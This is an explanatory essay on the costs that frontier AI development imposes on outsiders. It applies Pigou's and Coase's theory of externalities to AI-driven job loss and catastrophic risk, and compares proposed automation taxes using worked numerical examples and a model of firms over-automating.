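# The costs of frontier AI development to people outside it: job loss, catastrophic risk and public claims on training data

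## External costs and how frontier AI development creates them

The external costs of frontier AI development are costs that fall on people outside the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and that those companies do not pay. Two prominent candidates are the jobs people lose when AI does their work and the risk of a catastrophe, such as mass death through misuse of an AI system or a system that escapes human control. Whether either is an external cost, and what the public could claim if it is, depends on an economic theory developed about a century ago around the example of factory smoke.

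### Developers, deployers and outsiders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write prose, produce software and operate a computer, whereas older AI programs each did a single job. The companies that train these systems are called developers, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Universities now play a small part, as companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index.

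A deployer is a company or public body that uses an AI system, such as a bank whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's model. Developers also deploy their own systems, so one firm can be both a developer and a deployer.

An outsider is a person who neither builds frontier AI nor decides how others build it. Outsiders include call-centre workers whose employers buy chatbots, illustrators whose drawings went into training sets, and many people who use AI every day. A subscriber can stop paying, but that gives her almost no say over the next model.

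Building a leading AI system from scratch takes computing power, data and skilled staff, which together cost hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model learns general patterns of language and fact. They then refine the model, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and build it into a product. Total spending on computing power far exceeds the cost of any one model. Anthropic alone has commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus.

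AI developers pay chip makers and engineers, but many of the people who created the training data were neither asked nor paid, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 240 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Faivre and Cen equate to a few million books, and Meta trained the later Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Much of this text comes from the digital commons, the term Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) use in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* for the shared stock of writing, art, software and knowledge in digital form, including Wikipedia and Reddit. Developers can also generate artificial text for training, but Stanford HAI finds that it still does not replace real text in pre-training.

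### Private, external and social cost

An external cost (economists also say "negative externality") is a cost of an activity that falls on others and that the person or firm choosing the activity does not pay. The costs that the chooser does pay, such as fuel and wages, are private costs. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, writes the relation as a sum:

Social cost = external cost + private cost

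In the panel's example, the owner of a power station considers the cost of fuel and labour but gives little or no weight to the soot that harms the health of people nearby, because there is no market in which anyone charges for it.

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Pigou described the pattern behind external costs. One person, A, provides a service to another, B, who pays for it. In doing so, A also damages other people, who have no practical way to make A compensate them. Pigou's examples include a factory that spoils a residential district and a landowner who preserves game and whose rabbits overrun a neighbour's fields.

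Suppose a factory's output is worth 100 to its owner and costs 80 to produce, while its smoke does 30 of damage to the neighbours. The owner correctly expects a profit of 20 and goes ahead, because the neighbours bear the damage. Including their loss, the net result is 100 − 80 − 30 = −10, so the owner and neighbours together are worse off.

Pigou's remedy was to add the external cost to the owner's accounts through a tax. A tax of 30 turns the owner's profit of 20 into a loss of 10, and the factory stops. Economists say the tax *internalises* the external cost, meaning that whoever causes it now bears it. The tax does not always stop the factory. Suppose a filter that removes all the smoke costs 15. An untaxed owner will not buy it, because it would cut the profit from 20 to 5. A taxed owner will, provided the tax is on the smoke rather than on the factory itself. If the output were worth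 120 instead of 100, the owner could pay the tax, keep 10 and continue polluting. On Pigou's reasoning that is the right outcome, because the total is positive. The neighbours may disagree, because the 30 goes to the treasury and they receive none of it unless the government decides to pass it on.

When a harmful activity comes in degrees, as most do, a Pigouvian tax should equal the extra cost that one more unit imposes on others, not the average cost per unit. For example, a herd might stray onto a neighbour's crops, where the first animal destroys 1 ton, the second another 2 and the third another 3. The three animals destroy 6 tons, an average of 2 each. If the tax per animal were the value of 2 tons, an owner who gained the value of 2.5 tons from the third animal would add it, even though it destroys 3 tons and leaves the owner and neighbour worse off overall.

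### Bargaining, and where it breaks down

The example of the herd comes from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which attacks the tradition that followed Pigou. Coase objected that economists asked how to restrain A from harming B, when restraining A also harms A. He asked instead which of the two harms to allow. If the parties can bargain without cost, Coase argued, they will settle on the arrangement that produces the most value, regardless of who is legally liable.

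With crops at $1 a ton, a cattle-raiser who must pay for damage owes $3 in compensation for the third animal. If the cattle-raiser owes nothing, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the third animal removed, and the cattle-raiser gives up that $3 by keeping it. Either way, the animal has to earn more than $3 on top of its other costs, so the herd ends up the same size and the law determines only who pays whom.

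Similarly, the factory's neighbours lose 30 from its smoke and its owner gains 20 from running it, so both are better off if the neighbours pay the owner between 20 and 30 to stop.

| Arrangement | The factory | Owner | Neighbours | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, no bargain | runs | +20 | −30 | −10 |
| Tax of 30 | stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbours pay the owner 25 to stop | stops | +25 | −25 | 0 |
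| Owner must compensate the neighbours in full | stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Later economists turned this into the "Coase theorem", and the careful version is narrower than the popular one. As Medema (2020) states it, rational parties and costless dealing guarantee an efficient outcome, but not the same outcome regardless of who starts with the rights. That takes further conditions, roughly that people's wealth does not affect how much they would pay. Without them, who holds the right at the start can decide whether the factory runs. If the owner holds it and the neighbours are poor and can raise only 15, the owner turns them down and the factory runs. If the same neighbours hold a right to clean air, the owner would have to pay them at least 30, cannot afford to, and stops.

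Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". Somebody has to find the other parties, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If the 30 of damage is spread over 3,000 households, each loses only 0.01, which is too little to justify an evening's meeting. Each household also does best if the others pay, because cleaning the air for one household cleans it for its neighbours too. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, adds the condition that neither side knows more about the deal than the other. People who do not know that the smoke is harming them will offer nothing to stop it, and people not yet born cannot make an offer.

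All of these obstacles apply to frontier AI, so a private bargain between developers and everyone they affect is unrealistic. Billions of people are exposed to it, some of the possible harm would fall on future generations, and developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the training data for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

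If an external cost exists, something is wrong with the private decision, but a tax is not necessarily the right remedy. To set a tax equal to the damage, a government has to know how large the damage is, and Faivre and Cen, who favour taxing AI, concede that such costs are often hard to estimate. Coase thought regulation most promising when many people are involved, as with smoke, but he insisted that every remedy has costs of its own and that doing nothing sometimes costs least.

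### Customers, crimes and bad luck

Not every harm that a company does is an external cost. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, take the case of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. A failure could injure the driver or a pedestrian, perhaps in the same crash. The driver is a customer, and buyers who hear about bad brakes will pay less or shop elsewhere, so the manufacturer loses money by neglecting them. The pedestrian has no purchase to withhold. Hence the prediction of Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, that AI companies will spend too little on protecting people who are not their customers unless law or conscience makes up the difference. (Customers are not safe either if they cannot judge the product, and with AI they mostly cannot. But that is a failure of information between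 two parties to a deal, and better information could cure it. It would do little for the pedestrian.)

The idea of an external cost is most useful for activities that are lawful and worth having, where the damage is a by-product. A burglar also imposes costs on others without paying for them, but the law bans burglary outright instead of taxing it down to an acceptable level. One event can involve both a crime and an external cost. If a gang uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the break-in is a crime, while the developer's lawful decision to release a model that made it easier may carry an external cost.

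Hail that flattens a crop is bad luck, because nobody chose it and no tax could have changed anyone's decision. A boiler explosion may result from the owner's decision to save money on inspections, even if it looks like bad luck at first.

### How a risk counts as a cost

Suppose the factory gives off no smoke, but each year its boiler has a 1 in 100 chance of exploding and doing 3,000 of damage to the neighbours. The expected cost is the possible loss multiplied by its probability, or 3,000 × 0.01 = 30 a year. This is the same as before and has the same consequence. In a typical year nothing happens, the owner earns 20, and the neighbours have no damage to show a court. Over a hundred years, the owner earns 2,000 and the neighbours lose 3,000 on average.

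A risk can be counted as a cost before any harm occurs, as when an insurer charges for the risk of fire. Some foreign investments in Pigou's time helped to bring on wars, and he wanted to deduct from their returns both the cost of the wars and the cost of preparing for them, which a country pays even if war never comes. Faivre and Cen argue similarly that the mere possibility of an AI catastrophe imposes costs through fear and through what society does in response.

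The result depends heavily on the probability of an explosion. If that probability is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 100, the expected cost falls to 15, the total becomes 100 − 80 − 15 = +5, and the factory should run. A boiler inspector can look up how often boilers of that type have exploded, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

### The two costs and the claim on data

Job loss and catastrophic risk both appear to fit Pigou's pattern. A developer sells a system to a deployer, and someone outside the sale loses a job or lives with a slightly higher chance of disaster. Job loss fits less well because it reaches the worker through the labour market, and economists usually set aside harms that work only through prices and wages, which they call pecuniary externalities. AI's other external costs include emissions, misinformation, leaked personal data and higher electricity bills. Sherman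 (2026) explains in *Data centers and your electric bills* that the higher bills reach households across a whole grid, not only those near a data centre.

Chan and colleagues go beyond taxing the harm. They argue that outsiders bear costs of AI development and also supply, without being asked, the data it depends on, so the public should have a claim on that data. A public trust would license it to developers for a share of their revenue. Chan and colleagues focus on unemployment and the decay of the digital commons itself, so basing the same claim on catastrophic risk requires a further step in the argument.

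## When job loss counts as an external cost

A translation agency buys an AI system and dismisses a translator. Like the neighbours of a smoky factory, she is harmed by a decision she had no part in, and she gets none of the savings. Standard economics treats her loss differently from smoke damage because smoke destroys something, while cheaper translation mostly changes who gets the money.

### Harm through prices

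Smoke that ruins a neighbour's crops is a real externality ("technological" in the older literature) because it reduces how much the neighbour can grow, regardless of crop prices. A pecuniary externality harms someone through prices, and normally someone else has a matching gain. If AI lowers the price of a translated page from 30 to 20, a translator who still sells that page loses 10 and her customer gains 10. A tax on AI that restored the price to 30 would return the 10 to her only by taking it from the customer, and would also keep a more expensive method in use.

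Pigou's description of external costs, which Lagueux quotes in *Learning from the debate on externalities*, leaves out harm to "producers of like services", such as translators who compete with a translation system. Pigou discussed rival producers under a separate heading. After a debate that ran from the 1920s to the 1940s, most economists concluded that the waste he saw there was an illusion. When a growing industry bids up the price of land, for example, landowners earn more, but society has not used up any more land.

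Scitovsky (1954) made the classic case for the objection in *Two Concepts of External Economies*. He argued that in a competitive economy, waste comes from people affecting each other directly, outside the price system. But Berta (2017) explains in *On the definition of externality as a missing market* that Scitovsky had a second concept, taken from the theory of how poor countries industrialise. In that theory, price effects matter because an investment's private profit is not a good guide to whether it is worth making.

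### Missing markets

Losses and gains cancel only under certain assumptions, which Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) spell out in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. These are that everyone takes prices as given and does the best they can at those prices, supply equals demand, all profits go to people inside the economy under study, and the price change is small. A country that loses jobs to AI bought from abroad doesn't meet the condition on profits, because part of the gain goes to a foreign developer.

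Economists had long known that monopolies, pollution and distorting taxes upset the cancelling. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that imperfect information and incomplete markets do so too. A market is incomplete when people cannot trade something they would want to trade. A translator, for instance, cannot buy insurance against the automation of her occupation. (Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) had already put the point about missing insurance into a title, *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*.)

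Their test imagines a government that brings in a small tax, t, and then pays or charges each household just enough to leave it as well off as before. R is the money the government has left over. Starting from no tax at all,

dR/dt = Π − B

where Π is the change in firms' profits and B is the change in what households need to stay equally well off, counting only effects that do not come directly from prices. The pure price effects have already cancelled out. If Π − B is zero, no small tax can improve matters. If it is positive, a small tax leaves money over after everyone has had full compensation, and if it is negative, a small subsidy does.

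In a real economy Π − B is almost never zero, because market decisions also change things that have no price, such as how long people spend looking for work. Suppose ten firms in one town automate in the same month. Each dismissed worker makes all the others search longer for a job, and no firm pays for that extra time.

This answers the objection, but the result isn't specific to AI. Greenwald and Stiglitz think that "for practical purposes, all economies" have incomplete markets and imperfect information, so it applies equally to a supermarket that drives out the local grocers. It also doesn't determine whether the remedy is a tax or a subsidy. Anyone who says that AI job loss is an external cost still has to show which market is missing and whether that leads to too much automation or too little.

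### The same dismissal with and without waste

A firm pays a worker 60,000 a year. An AI system can do the same work for 20,000, all of which goes on real resources such as chips, electricity and engineers' time. The firm gains 40,000 a year by switching, but society's gain depends on what the worker does next.

| What happens to the worker | Firm | Worker | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon produces 45,000 in another job | +40,000 | −15,000 | +25,000 |
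| Is idle for a year and values the free time at 10,000 | +40,000 | −50,000 | −10,000 |

Suppose a firm gains 40,000 by cutting a worker's job. If she soon finds another job and loses only 15,000, the firm could compensate her in full and still be 25,000 ahead. Whether it should is a question of fairness, since there is no overall loss. If she stays out of work and loses 50,000, the firm could give her its entire gain and she would still be 10,000 short. The firm gains the same amount in both cases, so it has no financial reason to act differently.

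A firm compares the cost of the AI with the worker's wage, but the right comparison for society is with the value of whatever the worker would do instead. Automation is therefore wasteful when the AI costs less than the wage but more than that alternative is worth. Suppose the wage is 60,000. If the worker can move to a job worth 45,000, only AI costing between 45,000 and 60,000 is wasteful. If the worker would instead spend the year idle, valued at 10,000, the range widens to between 10,000 and 60,000, and a system costing 20,000 becomes wasteful.

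Coase would ask why the worker and the firm do not strike a bargain. The worker would be better off staying on for 19,000 than spending a year idle, and the firm would rather pay 19,000 than 20,000. Agreeing on that wage would eliminate the waste. But minimum wages and pay scales hinder such a deal, few employers would trust the goodwill of someone whose pay they had just cut by two thirds, and the worker does not know in advance that her search will take a year.

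The example is also sensitive to time. If the worker takes the 45,000 job after her idle year, society gains 25,000 in every year that follows, and it makes up the loss of 10,000 in about five months. Blocking the AI for good would then be a mistake. It would be much better to avoid the idle year, for instance by giving her long notice so that she can search or retrain while still employed. If she never works again, the loss of 10,000 recurs each year. (It also depends on what her free time is worth, which is hard to observe. At 25,000 instead of 10,000, even the idle year leaves society 5,000 ahead.)

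Faivre and Cen similarly argue that replacing labour "is not itself an externality", though its wider effects may be. They also argue that AI may cause more idle years than earlier machines did, because it can lower the value of the same skill in many occupations at once, leaving dismissed workers with fewer other jobs to move to. They do not measure this effect.

### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives the most fully developed argument that automation can be wasteful. In its model, firms automate one of two occupations. Wages in that occupation fall, and its workers have to wait for a chance to move to the other. Those who move may spend time unemployed or retraining, and they are permanently somewhat less productive in the new occupation because some of their skills do not carry over. Workers' income dips and then partly recovers, so they would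 like to borrow against the recovery, but they mostly cannot.

Beraja and Zorzi argue that automation imposes an external cost when displaced workers cannot borrow, because firms weigh the present against the future at the market interest rate and ignore these workers' much greater need for money now. For example, a worker who has 15,000 this year and expects 45,000 next year might give up 2,000 next year for an extra 1,000 now. A firm that can borrow at 5% needs only 1,050 next year to part with 1,000 today. Both would gain from a loan on terms between those two, but nobody lends to her because she has nothing to pledge except future wages. Automation makes this worse by reducing her income in the years when she has the least.

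A tax on automation is a clumsy substitute for the missing loan. It slows automation, which keeps wages in the threatened occupation higher during the early years. Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to US data, including wages by occupation since 1980, and calculated the best tax. It starts at roughly 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to about zero by year 25. This tax raises automation's half-life, a measure of how long it takes to spread, from 16 years to 22.

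The policy raises overall welfare by a modest 0.20%. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. In theory, a tax combined with programmes that help people change jobs can benefit displaced workers without making anyone else worse off.

The evidence for the borrowing problem is fairly good. Beraja and Zorzi cite studies that found that displaced workers' earnings fall and later partly recover, that people who lose their jobs try to borrow, and that many still cannot keep up their spending or pay for retraining.

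This argument applies less clearly to AI. Faster displacement would leave more workers short of money at once, which strengthens the case for slowing it down. But the argument assumes that incomes recover. If AI also takes over the jobs that displaced workers move into, they will have no higher future income to borrow against, and a delay would help them much less than a transfer.

Even where displaced workers' incomes recover, paying them is a more direct remedy than a tax. If the government could give them enough money to live on until then, this argument for a tax would no longer hold. To help them as much as the tax does, it would have to pay the average displaced worker about $20,000. Across the economy, that would cost orders of magnitude more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition.

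### Lost taxes and higher benefits

Governments tax wages and support people without them, so taxpayers bear part of the cost of a dismissal. Suppose the worker in the example pays 25% of her wage in tax, the firm pays 20% tax on its extra profit, and unemployment benefit is 15,000 a year.

| What happens to the worker | Firm | Worker | Treasury | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon produces 45,000 in another job | +32,000 | −11,250 | +4,250 | +25,000 |
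| Is idle for a year | +32,000 | −20,000 | −22,000 | −10,000 |

The totals are the same as before, because taxes and benefits only transfer money. But in the idle year, taxpayers lose more than the worker does. When the government raises taxes to fill the 22,000 gap, it causes further waste by discouraging work and spending elsewhere.

When the worker finds a new job quickly, the treasury gains revenue overall. This bears on Bill Gates's 2017 proposal for a robot tax to replace the revenue from jobs lost to automation, and on a similar point that Faivre and Cen make about payroll taxes and AI. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) reject that reasoning in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* In their model, automation increases output and with it total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. But their model has no unemployment, so it resembles the top row of the table. Faivre and Cen do not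 measure the fiscal loss, and the dispute depends on how long displaced workers stay out of work and how well governments tax the profits.

A subtler argument for taxing AI is fiscal. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that if a government already taxes one good, a small tax on a close substitute raises welfare, because it steers people back towards the good whose sale brings in revenue. Governments tax labour heavily, and AI is a substitute for it, so by analogy a small tax on AI might help. But Rebelo and colleagues cite a theorem that Diamond and Mirrlees published in 1971, which holds that a government with enough separate taxes should leave the machines that firms use in production untaxed, even if its other taxes distort people's choices. Having enough taxes here would mean setting different rates for a translator and a plumber on the same income, which no ordinary income tax allows.

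### Automation that saves little

Now suppose the AI costs 55,000 instead of 20,000, and the worker can still earn 45,000 elsewhere. The firm switches because it saves 5,000, but the worker loses 15,000. Society has spent 55,000 of resources to free someone who then produces 45,000, so it is 10,000 worse off even though the worker was never unemployed.

The problem comes from the gap between the worker's wage and what she can earn elsewhere, which economists call a rent. The firm counts the whole 60,000 wage as a saving, but 15,000 of it is rent, and ending a rent saves society nothing. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that this happens often. According to the summary of their work in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), innovation may favour "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much, and firms may target high-rent jobs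 in particular. The US tax system adds to the problem by favouring automation over other investment, according to research that Beraja and Zorzi cite.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also have historical evidence. In their account, as Axios reported in *The problem with automation* (2019), automation since the 1980s has worsened inequality, held wages down and hurt productivity. If automation had been saving a lot, productivity should have done better than that. But their evidence predates today's AI, and this channel narrows as AI gets cheaper. At 20,000, replacing a worker who has a 45,000 job to go to is a clear gain. At 5,000, it would be a gain even if she spent the year idle. (The argument about lost consumer spending runs the other way, with cheaper AI making matters worse.)

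### Health, families and towns

Long unemployment can make a person ill and put a family under strain. The worker's own illness is part of her loss, so the 50,000 in the example, which leaves it out, is too low. Her children, however, were never party to the employment contract, and no wage compensates them for the risk of harm. Harm to them is the part of job loss most like factory smoke, and it would enter B directly in the equation above.

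Some of a town's losses are pecuniary, meaning that money moves from some people to others. When a café loses its lunchtime customers, much of the money they spent there goes to other businesses. But if so many families leave that the school or the bus route closes, the people who stay suffer a real loss.

The weakest part of the case is the size of these harms. In Beraja and Zorzi's basic model, for example, a worker's welfare depends only on what she can consume, so the tax of 5 to 7% includes nothing for a damaged marriage or a closed school. If such harms are large, the right tax is higher, but the model can't be used to calculate how much higher.

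### Taxing automation for the sake of fairness

A government may want to tax automation even if no external cost exists. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, automation makes society richer overall but hurts people in routine jobs. The government would like to support them, but it can see only people's incomes, not their abilities. If it is generous to everyone on a low income, some highly paid people will cut their hours to collect the support. A robot tax narrows the pay gap, so well-paid people would have to work longer to earn a routine worker's income and have less reason to cut their hours. The government can then be more generous. However, the tax also reduces output, because firms use fewer robots than would be efficient.

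Costinot and Werning (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. Their method needs few assumptions about how robots and workers combine in production, and relies instead on estimates of how much robots have changed wages at different income levels. They also show that the best tax may fall as automation advances, even while inequality grows.

| Source | Reason for the tax | Rate | How it changes |
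|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | About 5% at first | Rises to 7% over a decade, then falls to about zero by year 25 |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Fairness to routine workers too old to change occupation | 5.1% from 2018, 2.2% from 2028, 0.6% from 2038 | Zero once those workers retire |
| Costinot and Werning | Fairness, by narrowing pay gaps | 3.78 to 6.42% in a 2022 draft; 1 to 3.7% in the published version, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* | May fall as automation advances |

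The tax rates are all small and surprisingly close, given how different the reasons for them are. The two papers that set out a timetable end with no tax. Both treat the problem as a transition, in which people who chose an occupation before the machines arrived need protection and those who come later can choose differently. That view is reasonable for industrial robots and routine work, but less reasonable for AI if young people cannot tell which skills will still be worth learning.

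Small taxes also stop only automation that saves the firm very little. A 7% tax on the AI system costing 20,000 adds 1,400 to its price, and the firm still dismisses the worker. On a system costing 57,000, the same tax brings the total to 60,990, and the worker keeps her job. Small taxes would therefore do almost nothing to stop a cheap system that leaves people idle, which is the case that worries most critics of AI.

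### Developer or employer

A dismissal due to AI requires both a developer that sells the system and a deployer that decides to let someone go. Because both contribute, causation alone does not settle who should pay, as in Coase's example of cattle that stray onto a neighbor's crops. It is more useful to ask whether the developer or the deployer can avoid the waste more cheaply.

The employer is usually better placed than the developer to limit the harm from job loss. It knows whom it is dismissing and whether it could move them to another post, and it can give a year's notice or pay for retraining. The developer sees only a customer using its model. If two agencies buy the same system, and one dismisses its translators while the other keeps them and takes on twice the work, a tax on the developer's sales would fall equally on both. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax works best close to the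 final user when harm grows with use and users have less harmful alternatives, and close to the developer when the harm arises in production and is hard to reverse. Job loss fits the first case better, so their rule would also place the tax nearer the employer.

However, a charge on dismissals would miss some firms that reduce employment by using AI. A new agency that starts with AI and three staff dismisses no one, though it may put an older agency with thirty translators out of business. A firm that stops hiring graduates also dismisses no one. The charge would favour both over the firm that employed people in the first place, and might make employers warier of hiring. A tax on AI use would apply to both, but it would also apply to uses that eliminate no jobs, and Faivre and Cen concede that replacing workers is hard to tell apart from helping them.

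The developer is most responsible when the problem lies in what it chooses to build. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that research favours replacing people when it could have made them more productive. If so, an individual employer can only choose from the products on sale. The fiscal problem comes largely from governments' decision to rely so heavily on taxing wages, and neither the developer nor the employer can fix that.

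Whoever is charged for a job loss may pass the charge on to someone else. Suppose one developer has no serious rivals and charges 50,000 for the system that costs 20,000 to run. The developer takes 30,000 of the 40,000 gain from replacing the worker, and the employer keeps 10,000. If the government charges the employer 15,000 per job replaced, the employer will refuse to buy unless the developer cuts its price by at least 5,000, so the developer bears part of the employer's charge. If several developers compete and the price is already down to 20,000, they can't cut it further without losing money, and the employer or its customers bear the whole charge.

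A charge on employers can reduce a developer's profits when the developer has market power, by cutting into its share of the gains from replacing workers. The size of the charge depends on what happens to those workers, regardless of the data used to train the system.

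## How lost consumer spending leads firms to automate too much

When a translator loses her job to automation, she eats out less and puts off replacing her car, and businesses that had no say in her dismissal lose sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026) models this loss. In the model, firms automate so much that they reduce their own profits as well as their workers' incomes, even though they all foresee the problem.

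### What one firm saves and what all firms lose

N identical firms sell in one market. People do all the work at first, and each firm chooses the share α of its tasks to hand over to AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 10 |
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.30 |
| s = w − c | Saving on each automated task | 0.70 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on these firms' products | 0.5 |
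| η | Share of lost pay that a displaced worker recovers from a new job or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Spending that the firms together lose for each automated task | 0.35 |
| k | How steeply the cost of fitting AI into the business rises | 1 |

The example values are illustrative, not estimates. A worker who loses pay of 1 recovers 0.30, so she is 0.70 worse off. She would have spent half of that, 0.35, with these firms. The ten firms share the market equally, so each loses 0.035 in sales. The firm that automated saves 0.70 and loses 0.035, while its nine rivals lose 0.315 between them.

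A firm does not automate everything, because it starts with the easy tasks and the later ones are harder to fit in. The next task costs kα to integrate, on top of the price of the AI. Compared with a world without automation, a firm's profit per task changes by

sα − ℓᾱ − (k/2)α²

where ᾱ is the average share automated across all N firms. If one firm raises its own α, the average rises by only 1/N as much. It therefore keeps automating until the saving on the next task, less its own lost sales, equals the integration cost:

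s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k. Subtracting the second from the first gives the excess:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

In the example, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, 31.5 percentage points more than the joint optimum of 35%. The next table shows one firm's profit per task in four situations, relative to its profit when no firm automates.

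| | The nine others automate 35% | The nine others automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.038 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +0.111 | +0.012 |

Each firm gains about 0.05 by automating more, whatever the others do. But when all ten automate more, each ends up with 0.012 instead of the 0.061 it could have had. Workers' income, including what displaced workers recover, also falls by 47% instead of 24%.

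This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves them all worse off. A promise to hold back on automation would not help, because each firm gains by breaking it even if it trusts the others to keep it. *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (Ganz, 2026) presents the argument as a restatement of Marx, who held that competition forces firms into choices that keep each of them in business but undermine the system they all depend on.

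### Monopolies, rivals and better AI

With one firm (N = 1), the excess is zero. A monopolist that automates a task loses the full 0.35 in sales itself, so it stops at 35% without any tax or agreement. More competition makes the excess larger because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales it causes. Two firms would automate 52.5%, and a hundred would automate almost 70%.

This is a weak argument for monopoly, even leaving aside the high prices that monopolies charge. It applies only if the monopolist sells the things its former workers used to buy, as a mining company might if it also owned the only shop in town. If a single company controlled all translation and dismissed its staff, the lost sales would fall on grocers and landlords, so the company would have no more reason to limit automation than a small agency has.

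Cheaper AI raises the level of automation firms choose and the level that would be best for them jointly by the same amount, so the excess stays the same. It can, however, lead to excess automation in markets where automation was previously unprofitable. The excess grows when AI produces more per task than a person does, because each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by automating. Since they all expand together, none gains market share.

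### Which policies reduce the excess

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas put six policies through the model. With the example's numbers, their formulas give the following results.

| Policy | Excess automation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 31.5 |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.6 | 18 |
| Workers receive all the firms' profits | 28.6 |
| Basic income of any size | 31.5 |
| Tax on profits at any rate | 31.5 |
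| Five of the ten firms agree to choose together | 17.5 |
| Tax of 0.315 on each automated task | 0 |

Retraining reduces ℓ because displaced workers who recover more of their pay also spend more. Firms then automate slightly more than before (68%), but the joint optimum rises by much more, to 50%. Full recovery would close the gap between firms' choice and the joint optimum, and if workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The paper still counts retraining as only a partial remedy, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

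When firms give workers a share of profits, workers spend only half of that money at those firms. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because it would get back five cents in sales for each dollar it gave away.

A universal basic income paid from general revenue goes to employed and dismissed workers alike, so it raises every firm's sales without changing what the firm gains by automating one more task. It could make the problem worse if the extra sales attracted more competitors. Payments to displaced workers alone, such as wage insurance, raise η and work like retraining. A tax on profits also fails, because the α that maximises a firm's profit also maximises the 80% left after a 20% tax.

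Bargaining does not eliminate the excess automation, whether workers negotiate with their employers or firms negotiate with each other. A worker can negotiate severance pay with her own employer, and a payment of 0.20 per task would narrow the excess to 22.5 points. But most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, whose owners are not part of that negotiation. The paper also considers a version in which AI agents bargain for workers using property rights in training data. Payment for data could compensate a translator, but it would give her employer no reason to care about another firm's sales. The firms could bargain with each other, but each would do better outside the agreement, and none can easily check how much the others automate.

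The automation tax closes the gap because it charges each firm what its automation costs its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With the tax, a firm automates (0.70 − 0.315 − 0.035)/1 = 35% of its tasks. The AI costs 0.30 per task, so a tax of 0.315 more than doubles its price. This tax rate is far above the 5 to 7% that Beraja and Zorzi calculated for workers who cannot borrow.

Whether the firms' owners gain from the tax depends on where the revenue goes. If the government returns it to the firms in equal shares, each makes the same +0.061 profit as in the joint optimum. If the money leaves the sector, each firm ends up at −0.049, below the +0.012 it had in the untaxed race. Splitting the revenue equally among all workers, who spend half of it with the firms, brings profits to about +0.006. Workers would gain a good deal from that split and owners would lose slightly, so the claim that everyone benefits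 holds only if the government returns at least part of the revenue to the firms that automate.

### Wages, owners and entry

In the basic model, wages and the number of firms are fixed, and owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax all three assumptions.

Falling wages slow automation by making workers cheaper to keep, but firms still automate too much. At a wage of 0.60, for instance, s is 0.30 and ℓ is 0.21, so firms would automate 27.9% of tasks, while the joint optimum would be 9%. The excess would disappear if wages fell almost to the cost of AI, because automation would then save almost nothing.

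If owners spend half their profits in the sector, as workers do with their pay, the excess automation falls from 31.5 to 28.6 points. It disappears if owners spend all their profits there. Free entry does not help, because new firms face the same incentives and divide the market further.

How owners use their gains matters more in a model of the whole economy. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, lets prices adjust and models households that differ in skill and wealth. Automation lowers total consumption when ownership is concentrated, low-skilled workers are highly exposed and find it harder to move up, and AI makes existing equipment obsolete. It raises consumption when productivity gains are stronger, ownership is broader and the other conditions are milder. A rough comparison with US data puts the current economy near the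 boundary between a fall and a rise in consumption. Because Bayraktar chose several of the key settings to build the scenarios, the result is stronger evidence that consumption could move in either direction than that it would move in a particular direction in the United States.

### Lost sales and lower prices

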